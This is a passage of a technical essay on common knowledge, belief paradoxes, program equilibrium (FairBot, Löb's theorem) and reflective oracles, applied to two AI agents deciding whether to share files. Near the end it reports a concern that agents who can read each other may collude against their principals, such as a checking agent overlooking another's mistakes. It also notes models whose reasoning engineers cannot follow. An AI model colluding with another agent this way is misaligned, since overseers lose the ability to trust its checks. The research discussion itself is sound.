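A cannot tell situation 3 from 4, and B cannot tell 2 from 3. We start with all four situations and apply the operation repeatedly. The first step keeps situations 1 and 2, where both agents know that they share a principal. The second step keeps only the situations where both know that they are in 1 or 2. This removes situation 2, because B cannot rule out 3 there. A third step changes nothing, so the shared principal is common knowledge only in situation 1.

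The equation has a second solution, the empty set, which describes a state that never occurs. Barwise therefore defined common knowledge as the largest solution. A largest solution always exists because the operation is monotone, meaning that adding situations to X never removes any from the result. If whatever agents know is true, and they know what they know and what they don't, the largest solution is the same as the endless chain. The agents only have to recognise that they are in a situation like the first one, not work through infinitely many levels.

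### When instructions define principals in a circle

Instructions can also be circular. Suppose A is instructed to serve whomever B serves, and B to serve whomever A serves. Both obey if they both serve company X, but the same is true of company Y or any other principal, so the instructions don't determine whom they should serve. If A starts with X and B with Y, and they always update at the same moment, they will swap principals forever.

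Now suppose A must serve B's principal, but B must serve anyone except A's principal. A obeys only if they have the same principal, and B obeys only if they have different ones, so no assignment of principals satisfies both rules. If there are only two companies and both agents keep updating at the same time, they will cycle through all four combinations of principals.

Two agents can each be told to serve anyone except the other's principal without contradiction, since A can serve X while B serves Y. Instructions with "anyone except" become contradictory when following them around the circle would require a principal to differ from itself. The definition of common knowledge contains nothing like "anyone except", so it cannot lead to this contradiction.

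A can detect both kinds of circle when it checks B's credential. If the credential names another agent as B's principal, A looks up that agent's principal, and continues until it reaches a person or an organisation. If A returns to an agent it has already looked up, no agent in the circle has established a principal. The Agent Identity Protocol avoids this because each delegation chain starts with a block that the person's system has signed.

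### A contradictory circle of beliefs

A circle of beliefs can be contradictory too. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, give this example:

"Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

Here, an assumption is a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. If Bob considers exactly three situations possible, he assumes that one of those three holds. He also believes every weaker statement that is true in all three, but he doesn't assume it.

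To see the contradiction, we ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

- If she does, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true. In her view his assumption is right, so she does not believe that it is wrong.
- If she does not, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false. In her view his assumption is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong.

Both answers contradict themselves, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

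The formal version replaces "wrong" with a statement about what each person considers possible. Let P_a(x, y) mean that Ann in state x considers Bob's state y possible, and let P_b(y, x) mean the reverse. "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" becomes

D(x): for every y, if P_a(x, y), then not P_b(y, x).

In other words, every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible is one in which he has ruled out her actual state.

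The five types from the file-sharing example show how this causes a problem. Doubting A expects to meet Suspicious B, which is certain that it faces a rival's agent, so D is true of Doubting A. D is false of Trusting A and Rival A, because each expects to meet a type of B that is right about it.

Suppose we add Informed B, which knows about A's mistake and is certain that it faces Doubting A. Since D is true only of Doubting A, Informed B assumes D. To complete the paradox, we add Knowing A, which is certain that it faces Informed B. Informed B has ruled out Knowing A, so D is true of Knowing A as well. D is now true of two types, but Informed B considers only one of them possible, so it no longer assumes D. If we change Informed B so that it considers both types possible, it no longer rules out Knowing A. D is then false of Knowing A, and Informed B again considers the wrong set of types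 possible.

The problem does not arise if Bob only has to believe D. Before we changed Informed B, it was certain that it faced Doubting A, so it believed D, and Knowing A could correctly believe that Informed B believed D. Brandenburger and Keisler prove more generally that in some models a player can believe any statement about the other player that is true in at least one state.

### No model contains every assumption

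Brandenburger and Keisler use the paradox to prove that no model of two players is complete for its own first-order language. A model lists each player's possible states and what the player considers possible about the other in each state. It is complete for a language if, for every statement in the language that is true of some state of one player, the other player assumes that statement in some state. The first-order language can combine statements about what the players consider possible using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

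They also locate the gaps. In every model, at least one of these six statements, or its counterpart with the players exchanged in the case of the first, is missing from the other player's possible assumptions:

1. a statement that is true in every state
2. Bob rules out nothing
3. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
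6. Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

The original five types have a gap at the first statement because no type of A considers both types of B possible.

For finite lists, we can see part of the difficulty by counting. B's two types form three non-empty sets, so A needs three types to be able to assume each set. A's three types form seven non-empty sets, so B then needs seven types. A would then need 127, and B about 1.7 × 10^38, with each longer list requiring the other to grow again. The theorem also covers infinite models, but counting isn't enough to prove it for them, because they can have as many states as their language has statements.

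A designer can build a one-sided model by fixing B's list of types and giving A a type for every set of B's types. This works as long as B does not also need a type for every set of A's types.

### The diagonal argument behind the paradox

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) shows that the paradox reduces to an argument about one person. We make a table with a row and a column for each of Ann's states. The entry in row x and column x′ is "yes" if Ann in state x considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x′ possible, and "no" otherwise. The diagonal entry for x shows whether Ann thinks that Bob may consider her actual state possible. D is true of exactly those states with "no" on the diagonal.

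Suppose that Ann in state x₀ believes that Bob assumes some property p. Then every state of Bob's that she considers possible allows for exactly those of her states that have p, so row x₀ has "yes" in exactly the columns of those states. If p is the property of having "no" on the diagonal, then the diagonal entry for x₀ is "yes" if and only if it is "no".

Cantor used the same kind of argument to prove that a set always has more subsets than members. F. William Lawvere generalised the argument in 1969. His lemma implies that if every property had a row in such a table, every operation on truth values would leave at least one value unchanged. But "not" turns true into false and false into true, so some property has no row. The lemma also gives Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

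Adding more agents does not remove the contradiction. Abramsky and Zvesper extend it to chains of any length, such as one agent believing that a second believes that a third assumes something about the first. Every such chain reduces to the same kind of table.

Removing "not" from the language helps. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". In these models, the players can express that Ann thinks Bob may have allowed for her state, but not the opposite, D. Abramsky and Zvesper explain that without negation, the operations in such a language are monotone and so have fixed points. The circular definition of common knowledge works for the same reason.

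Forbidding beliefs that refer directly to themselves does not prevent every paradox. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, describes an infinite series of pairs of players. In each pair, the first player believes that the second assumes that, in every later pair, the first player believes the second's assumption is wrong. Each belief is only about later pairs.

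Suppose the first player in pair 1 thinks the partner's assumption is right. Then in every later pair, the first player thinks the partner's assumption is wrong. This holds in pair 2, but it also holds in every pair after pair 2, which is what the second player in pair 2 assumes. So the first player in pair 2 should think that assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If the first player in pair 1 instead thinks the partner's assumption is wrong, then in some later pair the first player thinks the partner's assumption is right, and the same contradiction arises there.

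Karimi also treats the pairs as the same two agents at successive times. The series has to be endless. In a finite series, the last pair would have no later pairs to be wrong about, so we could settle each pair's beliefs in turn, working backwards from the last.

### Why a universal type space can still exist

The theorem is consistent with the existence of the universal type space, which contains every coherent belief hierarchy about a suitable set of basic facts. The two results are about different kinds of completeness.

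| What the model must contain | Is there such a model? |
|---|---|
| every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, if the basic facts form a compact set | yes |
| a counterpart of every probabilistic type space, without the compactness condition | yes |
| a counterpart of every knowledge space | no |
| a state that believes each possible statement about the other player | yes |
| a state that assumes each possible statement in the model's first-order language | no |

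The universal type space only needs a type for each probability distribution over the facts and the other agents' types. It does not need a type whose strongest belief is D, or any other statement the designer can write down.

An agent whose beliefs are described by a probability distribution may not have a strongest belief. Suppose A thinks that a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A is certain that the number isn't exactly 0.5, because any single value has probability zero. If A is certain that the number lies in some set, A is also certain that it lies in that set with one value removed. There is no smallest such set, so A has beliefs but no assumption in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense.

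Mertens and Zamir's proof that the universal type space exists relied on topological assumptions such as compactness. Heifetz and Samet's *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998) proves that a universal space exists without any topological assumptions, but notes that this space may leave out some coherent hierarchies, because without topology a coherent hierarchy does not always describe a type. This gap does not matter for a finite list of principals, because a finite set is always compact.

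*Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events* (Guarino, 2022) extends the result to conditional beliefs, which describe what an agent would believe after learning that a particular event had occurred. For example, A might learn that B had failed a credential check.

By contrast, Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that knowledge has no universal space. The rank of a knowledge space measures how complicated its descriptions of knowledge are. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Hierarchies of knowledge*, define it as the number of steps needed to generate all the space's events, starting with the basic facts and repeatedly adding statements about who knows what. This number can be infinite. A knowledge space has a counterpart only inside spaces of equal or higher rank (Heifetz and Samet 1998). Since there is no highest rank, no space can contain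 all the others.

Describing beliefs with probabilities avoids a problem that arises in describing knowledge. Suppose A wonders how many levels of knowledge two other agents, C and D, have about their shared principal. A thinks they may have any finite number of levels. A may or may not also think they could have common knowledge, and no statement about finitely many levels settles whether A does. A full description of A's knowledge therefore needs another step after all the finite ones, and further questions can arise after that step.

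If A has probabilities instead, its probabilities for the finite levels determine its probability of common knowledge. Suppose A's probability that C and D have at least n levels is 0.4 + 0.6/n. As n grows, this falls towards 0.4, so A's probability that they have common knowledge must be 0.4.

Despite these limits, A and B can share a particular belief about their principal. Among the five types, Trusting A and Trusting B are certain of each other, so it is common belief between them that they both work for the company, even though the list has gaps. In the example with four situations, the announcement makes the shared principal common knowledge. But the agents cannot have models of each other without gaps if those models must cover every assumption that their own first-order language can describe.

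The gaps matter more for general theories of rational play. Brandenburger and Keisler point out that two well-known explanations of why players reason backwards from the end of a game rely on complete models and have to restrict the language in which the players form their beliefs. For A and B, a gap matters only if the missing belief would change either agent's choice, as Informed B's would.

### Messages that become false when A believes them

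The wording of a message can also prevent it from becoming common knowledge. Suppose B tells A, "I work for N and you do not know it." This may be true when B sends it, but A can never know that the whole statement is true, because knowing that B works for N would make the second half false. Philosophers call such a statement a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who discussed the oddity of asserting "p is true, but I do not believe it".

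Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, calls a statement unknowable if an agent can never believe it while it is true, and unbelievable if an agent can never believe it at all. Every unknowable statement φ is equivalent to "φ is true, and the agent does not believe φ", so it is also a fixed point, this time of the operation that adds "and the agent does not believe it" to a statement.

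An agent cannot falsely believe a Moore sentence if its beliefs are consistent and it believes that it has each belief it actually has. Without this awareness, it can make the mistake. For example, A might have accepted that B works for N but still rely on an outdated record of its own beliefs, which lists B's principal as unknown.

This differs from the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox, where the diagonal argument alone makes it impossible for Ann to believe that Bob assumes D. Yamada shows that she cannot believe this even if she has no awareness of her own beliefs, as long as those beliefs are consistent.

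Logicians model a truthful public announcement by removing every situation in which it would have been false. Before B's message, A considers two situations possible: B works for N, or B works for someone else. The message is true only in the first, so the announcement removes the second. A now knows that B works for N, which makes the message false. Yamada calls such a statement self-refuting.

Yamada connects this with unbelievable statements in a model with one agent whose knowledge is always true and who knows what it does and does not know. Building on work by Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard, Yamada shows that a statement is unbelievable for this agent exactly when a truthful announcement of it always rules something out and it becomes false after a finite number of announcements. Yamada expects a similar result for several agents but leaves the proof to future work. The example of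 B's message doesn't depend on it, since we can check the example's two situations directly.

With several agents, one may be able to believe a statement that another cannot. For example, A can believe "A knows that B works for N, and B thinks A may not know this," but B cannot if B knows its own beliefs. If A tells B the statement and B trusts A, B learns that A knows. This makes the second half of the statement false but gives the agents another level of knowledge.

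A vaguer message can remain true. B might say, "Either I work for N and you do not know it, or I run on model M and you do not know it." A can consistently believe this because the message does not reveal which half is true. But A would still not know B's principal, so the message would not help A decide whether to share.

This affects the test suggested earlier, in which the company asks each agent to restate an announcement before the exchange. An agent that repeats "B works for N and A does not know it" would be wrong about the present, even if it remembered the message perfectly. The correct answer is that B works for N. B can avoid the problem by leaving out the second clause or adding a time to it. "I work for N, and before 12:00 you did not know it" can still be true after A has read it, so both agents can know it.

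## Agents that read or predict each other

Agents that try to predict each other can end up reasoning in circles. Software agents may be able to avoid this in a way people can't, because one program can read another's code. If A could read B's program, it might work out directly whether B will share. Game theorists have studied this idea since the 1980s, mainly with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect. The file exchange is easier in one respect, because an agent that knows its colleague will share does best by sharing too.

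### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program reads the other's code and then acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who replaced one copy with any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code, or against the same program written in another language.

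For A and B, an exact match has a more serious weakness. A rival that obtained A's program could run an identical copy. This wouldn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy would cooperate, but in the file exchange A would lose 20 even though the copy shared too.

Reading code also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in definite actions remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Two programs that ignore each other's code and always withhold are therefore still in equilibrium.

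A more flexible program could run the other program's code to see what it chooses, then make the same choice. But if both programs work this way, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a remedy in which each program sometimes acts without simulating the other. Suppose each program cooperates without simulating 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies this, so both players cooperate. A program that always defected would get only 1.1 on average against this one, so a player would not gain by switching to it. In the file exchange, A would lose an average of 1 under the same rule if B always withheld, because A would share alone 5% of the time.

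### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues avoid simulation with a program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove from Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode programs and proofs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

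Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is not obvious, since each program's search for a proof that the other will cooperate seems to depend on the other's search, and one might expect both to fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first.

The notation □φ means "Peano Arithmetic can prove φ". Löb's theorem is that if Peano Arithmetic can prove □φ → φ, it can prove φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that if φ has a proof, then φ is true, yet Peano Arithmetic can't prove even that unless it can also prove φ.

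The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed to be equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ is provable.
2. A proof of ψ also gives a proof of "if ψ is provable, then φ". Together with step 1, this gives a proof of φ. Peano Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
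3. By assumption, it also proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can prove □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

To apply the theorem, let P be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Q be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines.

| Line | Reason |
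|---|---|
| □P → Q and □Q → P | each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does |
| (□P and □Q) → (P and Q) | this combines the two statements above |
| □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q) | a proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
| □(P and Q) → (P and Q) | this joins the previous two lines |
| P and Q | Löb's theorem |

The fourth line describes what would happen if a proof of cooperation existed, without assuming that one does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains this for a FairBot facing its own copy. If there were such a proof, the program's condition would be met, so it would cooperate.

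Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem equally consistent, because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects only if it finds none. The argument depends on what the programs do rather than how their code is written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof requires slightly stronger axioms than Peano Arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, one must know that Peano Arithmetic doesn't falsely prove that the program cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own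 consistency.

| Program | Against its own copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Simulates, with a 5% chance of cooperating outright | cooperates | cooperates | defects 95% of the time |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | defects |

PrudentBot's extra test would be a mistake in the file exchange, because A has no reason to exploit a colleague that shares unconditionally. A gets 10 by sharing with such a colleague and 0 by withholding.

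### Proof searches that must stop

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version of FairBot checks only proofs of fewer than k characters, and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is very small, two copies defect against each other because any such proof would be too long. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate once k is large enough.

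In outline, the theorem concerns a statement p(k) about the search limit k, and a function f(k) that grows fast enough. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. It can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch extends this to pairs of different programs. Under large enough limits, they cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The allowed proof length must grow with the length of the other program.

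According to Levine, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a related problem, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but their version uses their own specially designed proof system. Levine still lists finding an explicit k for a standard proof system as an open problem, so a company can't yet look up how much computing its agents would need.

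Even an unlimited search would resolve only some of A's doubts. In the earlier example, A doubted whether B was a colleague, whether anyone had misled B, and whether B would share. A proof that B's program shares would remove only the last doubt, raising q from 0.71 to 0.89. If the proof covered everything B might read, it could also remove the doubt about manipulation. But A still wouldn't know whom B works for, since a rival can also write a program that provably shares.

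If A and a rival's agent both ran FairBot with "share" in place of "cooperate", each would prove that the other shares, so both would share and lose 20. A should therefore share only if B also has a valid credential.

### Revealing a principal only in exchange

Showing a credential can reveal things a company may want to hide from rivals, such as which agents work for it or that it is negotiating at all. But if A and B work for the same company and each waits for the other to identify itself first, they may never learn that they do.

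Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a solution called conditional disclosure. An agent reveals its private information only to a program that will reveal its own in return and use both in an agreed way. For A and B, the private information is the identity of each one's principal. They could agree to compare the two principals, share the files if they match, and otherwise delete the answer.

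Suppose 20% of the agents that A meets are colleagues and credentials are perfect. A gains 10 when a colleague shares with it and loses 4 when an outsider learns its principal. If A always identifies itself first and colleagues then share, it expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, so it does better to stay silent. With conditional disclosure, A reveals nothing to an agent that refuses the terms. If colleagues accept and outsiders refuse, A expects 0.2 × 10 = 2.

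Each program's rule now depends on the other's, as with two FairBots. Either a proof search or a simulation that sometimes stops early could resolve this circular dependence. A program that stopped early 5% of the time, and revealed its principal whenever it did, would lose 0.2 on average with each outsider.

For this to work, A must be able to check that B reveals its real principal and that B is running the program A has read. The first check requires a signed credential, because a rival's program could otherwise satisfy the agreement by printing a false name. Without the second check, B could run a different program that records A's principal before deleting the answer. Attestation of B's software could help prevent this.

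The agents still reveal some information even when both keep to the terms. If an agent that accepts learns only that the principals differ, it can rule out its own company as the other agent's principal. If only two companies are possible, it has identified the other agent's principal.

### When two exact predictors clash

Agents that can't read each other's code may still learn to predict each other from experience. As with a list of guessed types, A will learn to predict B if A's prior gives positive probability to what B actually does. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this condition "a grain of truth" in 1993.

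The condition is hard to meet when both agents learn, because A's best strategy depends on its beliefs about B, and B's on its beliefs about A. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the grain of truth problem as finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

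A small set of strategies is easy to find for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set either cooperates until some fixed round and then defects, or never defects first, and all of them defect forever after any defection. A player who is sure that the other follows one of these strategies has a best reply that is also in the set. But the set leaves out nearly everything else that a program might do.

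Larger sets have a problem when one agent gains by being unpredictable. Suppose A has time for only one of two identity checks, and an impostor can prepare a forgery for only one of them. The impostor wins if it prepared for the check A runs, and A wins otherwise. This is matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

Suppose A and the impostor can each predict the other's choice exactly. If A plans to run the first check, the impostor foresees this and prepares for it. A foresees that and switches to the second check. The impostor then prepares for the second, so A switches back to the first. No pair of definite choices fits both predictions, just as no assignment of principals satisfied the rules when A had to serve B's principal and B had to serve anyone except A's.

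### An oracle that is allowed to randomise

Wyeth and colleagues resolve the clash with a reflective oracle, an idea from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program could always answer. Programs can ask it whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, produces a certain output with probability above p.

The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a contradiction.

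Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will choose the first check with probability above 1/2, and then chooses the first check only if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program chooses the first check with probability 1 − r.

- If r is below 1/2, the program chooses the first check more than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer yes every time, so r would be 1.
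- If r is above 1/2, the program chooses it less than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer no every time, so r would be 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the program chooses it exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so the oracle answers yes half the time, and the program cannot make it wrong. In the game with two checks, A and the impostor also choose each check half the time, so A catches the impostor in half of their encounters.

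Some programs never finish, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to some output and answers accordingly. It can therefore give consistent answers about agents that would simulate each other forever if they tried to predict each other directly.

### What the learning agents can achieve

Wyeth and colleagues' solution uses the set of strategies that a program can follow with access to random numbers and one fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute. It also contains a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, and an agent can use it as its prior. Because the best reply to such a prior is also in the set, each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others.

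Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results. In the first, the agents play a known game repeatedly, see each other's actions and always choose what is best given their own beliefs. Their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

The second result covers agents that don't know the game and may not know at first that other agents exist. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fail in this setting because they may think that trying something new is too dangerous. The agents instead use Thompson sampling, in which each agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The probability that each agent's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1 over time.

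These results seem to conflict with earlier proofs that such learning is impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with small random changes to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to it, and the changes almost certainly prevent this. Without randomising, the players either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a correct prediction. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their model doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

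The convergence results don't determine whether A and B will share or withhold, since "both share" and "both withhold" are both Nash equilibria between colleagues. Suppose each agent initially estimates a 0.6 probability that the other will share. If they care only about the current exchange, both withhold. Each then sees the other withhold and lowers its estimate, so the agents learn to predict each other correctly but never share.

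No ordinary program can provide exactly what these agents need. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers. But the program can't determine how close its latest guess is. A's computed probability that B will share might stay at 0.9 for a million steps and then fall to 0.1.

### Treating similarity as evidence

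The agents discussed so far treat their own choices as separate from what they are trying to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Learning about its own behaviour can therefore change what it expects from an agent that resembles it.

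The clearest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. Its choice doesn't affect the copy, so it should defect. In evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice indicates about the rest of the world. If it cooperates, the copy almost certainly does too, so cooperating is the better choice. Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason evidentially.

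Similarity can also be partial in the file exchange. Suppose A is certain that B is a colleague and thinks there is a 60% chance that B is a copy that will make the same choice as A. If B is not a copy, A thinks it is as likely to share as not. If A shares, the probability that B shares is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so A expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An agent that ignored the similarity would put the probability that B shares at 0.5, expect to lose 5 by sharing, and withhold.

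Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own choice should count as evidence in this way, and causal decision theory, which says it should not, remains the more orthodox view. The dispute matters less here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because sharing is a causal reasoner's best reply if it expects its copy to share. But it needs a reason other than its own choice to expect that.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations will expect other agents to be somewhat similar to itself, even before observing any of them. Their ideal agents start with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. Two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, because the second description can reuse much of the first, so universes with similar agents get more probability.

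If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria". In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Some of these beliefs can be wrong. For example, if A never shares, it may never discover that it was wrong about what B would have done if A had shared.

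Meulemans and colleagues also rely on reflective oracles to satisfy the grain of truth condition, so a company could not run their ideal agents either. They suggest the framework is still a useful model for today's AI agents, which are built on models that predict both actions and observations.

### What the agents must know about each other's methods

Every agent in Wyeth and colleagues' model must consult the same reflective oracle. The researchers find this assumption hard to justify for people, but suggest that it might suit members of the same culture or partly cooperative systems.

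The file exchange shows why it matters that both agents consult the same oracle. Suppose A and B are colleagues, and each shares if the oracle answers that the other will share with probability above 2/3. A reflective oracle can consistently answer "yes" about both agents or "no" about both, so two oracles may give different answers. If A consults one that answers "yes" and B consults one that answers "no", A shares alone and loses 20, even though each oracle is consistent.

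The agents must also know that they are using the same method. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, illustrate this with two agents that hold the numbers 0 and 1. The agents exchange their numbers reliably and must settle on one. The first agent chooses either the smaller or the larger number but doesn't announce which one it chose. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge only if the first agent's strategy is. If the second agent doesn't know the strategy, it doesn't know the choice. If it knows the strategy but the first agent doesn't know that it does, the first agent doesn't know that the second knows the choice, and so on.

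They also give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The first player can hint to the third player that the third player's hand contains a 2, hoping the second player will infer that she holds the 1 that must be played first. The inference works only if the second player knows the first player's strategy, and the first player can safely rely on it only if he knows that she knows his strategy.

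If A reads B's code in secret, B has no reason to expect A to act on it. Even if both agents run FairBot, each must receive the other's code. If A doubts that its code has reached B, A faces the same problem as with the lost directory notes.

### Why reading the weights may not help

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Another program can easily copy them, but neither people nor programs can yet work out from them what the model will do in every case. Levine notes that even the engineers who build a model can often follow its thinking only through the text it writes as it reasons, and that newer models increasingly reason without such text. FairBot needs an exact proof, a far stronger requirement than a plausible explanation.

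An agent that has no proof could use probabilities instead. Levine describes a method called logical induction, which gives each mathematical statement a price, like that of a share that pays out if the statement is true. The method adjusts the prices so that no trader with limited computing power and bounded losses can make unlimited profits. In principle, A could use the price of "B's program will share" as an estimate while it continues to search for a proof. But the method is idealised and is not yet a practical way to inspect a large model.

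Testing B's behaviour has limits too. Levine recalls an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. It had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, and both aims had fitted the training equally well. A might likewise see B share in a hundred tests without learning whether B is loyal to the company or shares with anyone who asks.

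In most real encounters, agents have only partial information about each other. They may be able to question each other, or may know that they run on the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the other program's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs became more common.

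They worry that such cooperation may harm the principals. If one agent's task is to check the other's work, the two might agree to overlook each other's mistakes. A company that makes it easier for A and B to read each other may therefore help them collude against it as well as exchange files.

A could understand B's weights completely and still not know whom B works for, since rival companies can give identical copies of a model different instructions. Suppose all colleagues' agents and 40% of outsiders' agents run on the same model as A, and half of the agents A meets work for colleagues. If A finds that B's weights match its own, its estimate that B works for a colleague rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. If a colleague's agent would share with probability 0.8, q is only 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.57, so A should withhold.

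A would also need to see B's instructions and memory, which B's company may want to keep as secret as the file. Even then, A would need the company's signature on the instructions, because a rival could have written the same ones.

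## Testing whether language-model agents share the belief

A company that cannot work out its agents' beliefs from their weights can still study what they say and do. The easiest test is to ask the agents, but their answers may not reflect what they believe. After an announcement that A and B have the same principal, both may write "we both know that we work for the same company" only because it is a natural reply. A might write this and still withhold its file because it doubts that B will share.

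If both agents actually share, that is better evidence, but they may do so for the wrong reason. For example, similar training may have made both willing to share with anyone. The most useful evidence comes from changing only what each agent knows about the other's knowledge. If A and B share after a public announcement but withhold after private notices with the same content, the content alone cannot explain the difference.

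### How people respond to different levels of knowledge

Psychologists have tested people in this way. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) paired participants as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit or risk trying to work together, which earned them more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns. The researchers varied what a participant knew about whether working together would pay.

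| Level | What the participant knew | Tried to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Private | it would pay | about 15% |
| Secondary | it would pay, and the partner knew this | about 50% |
| Tertiary | as above, and the partner knew that the participant knew | about 50% |
| Common | a loudspeaker had announced it to both | about 85% |

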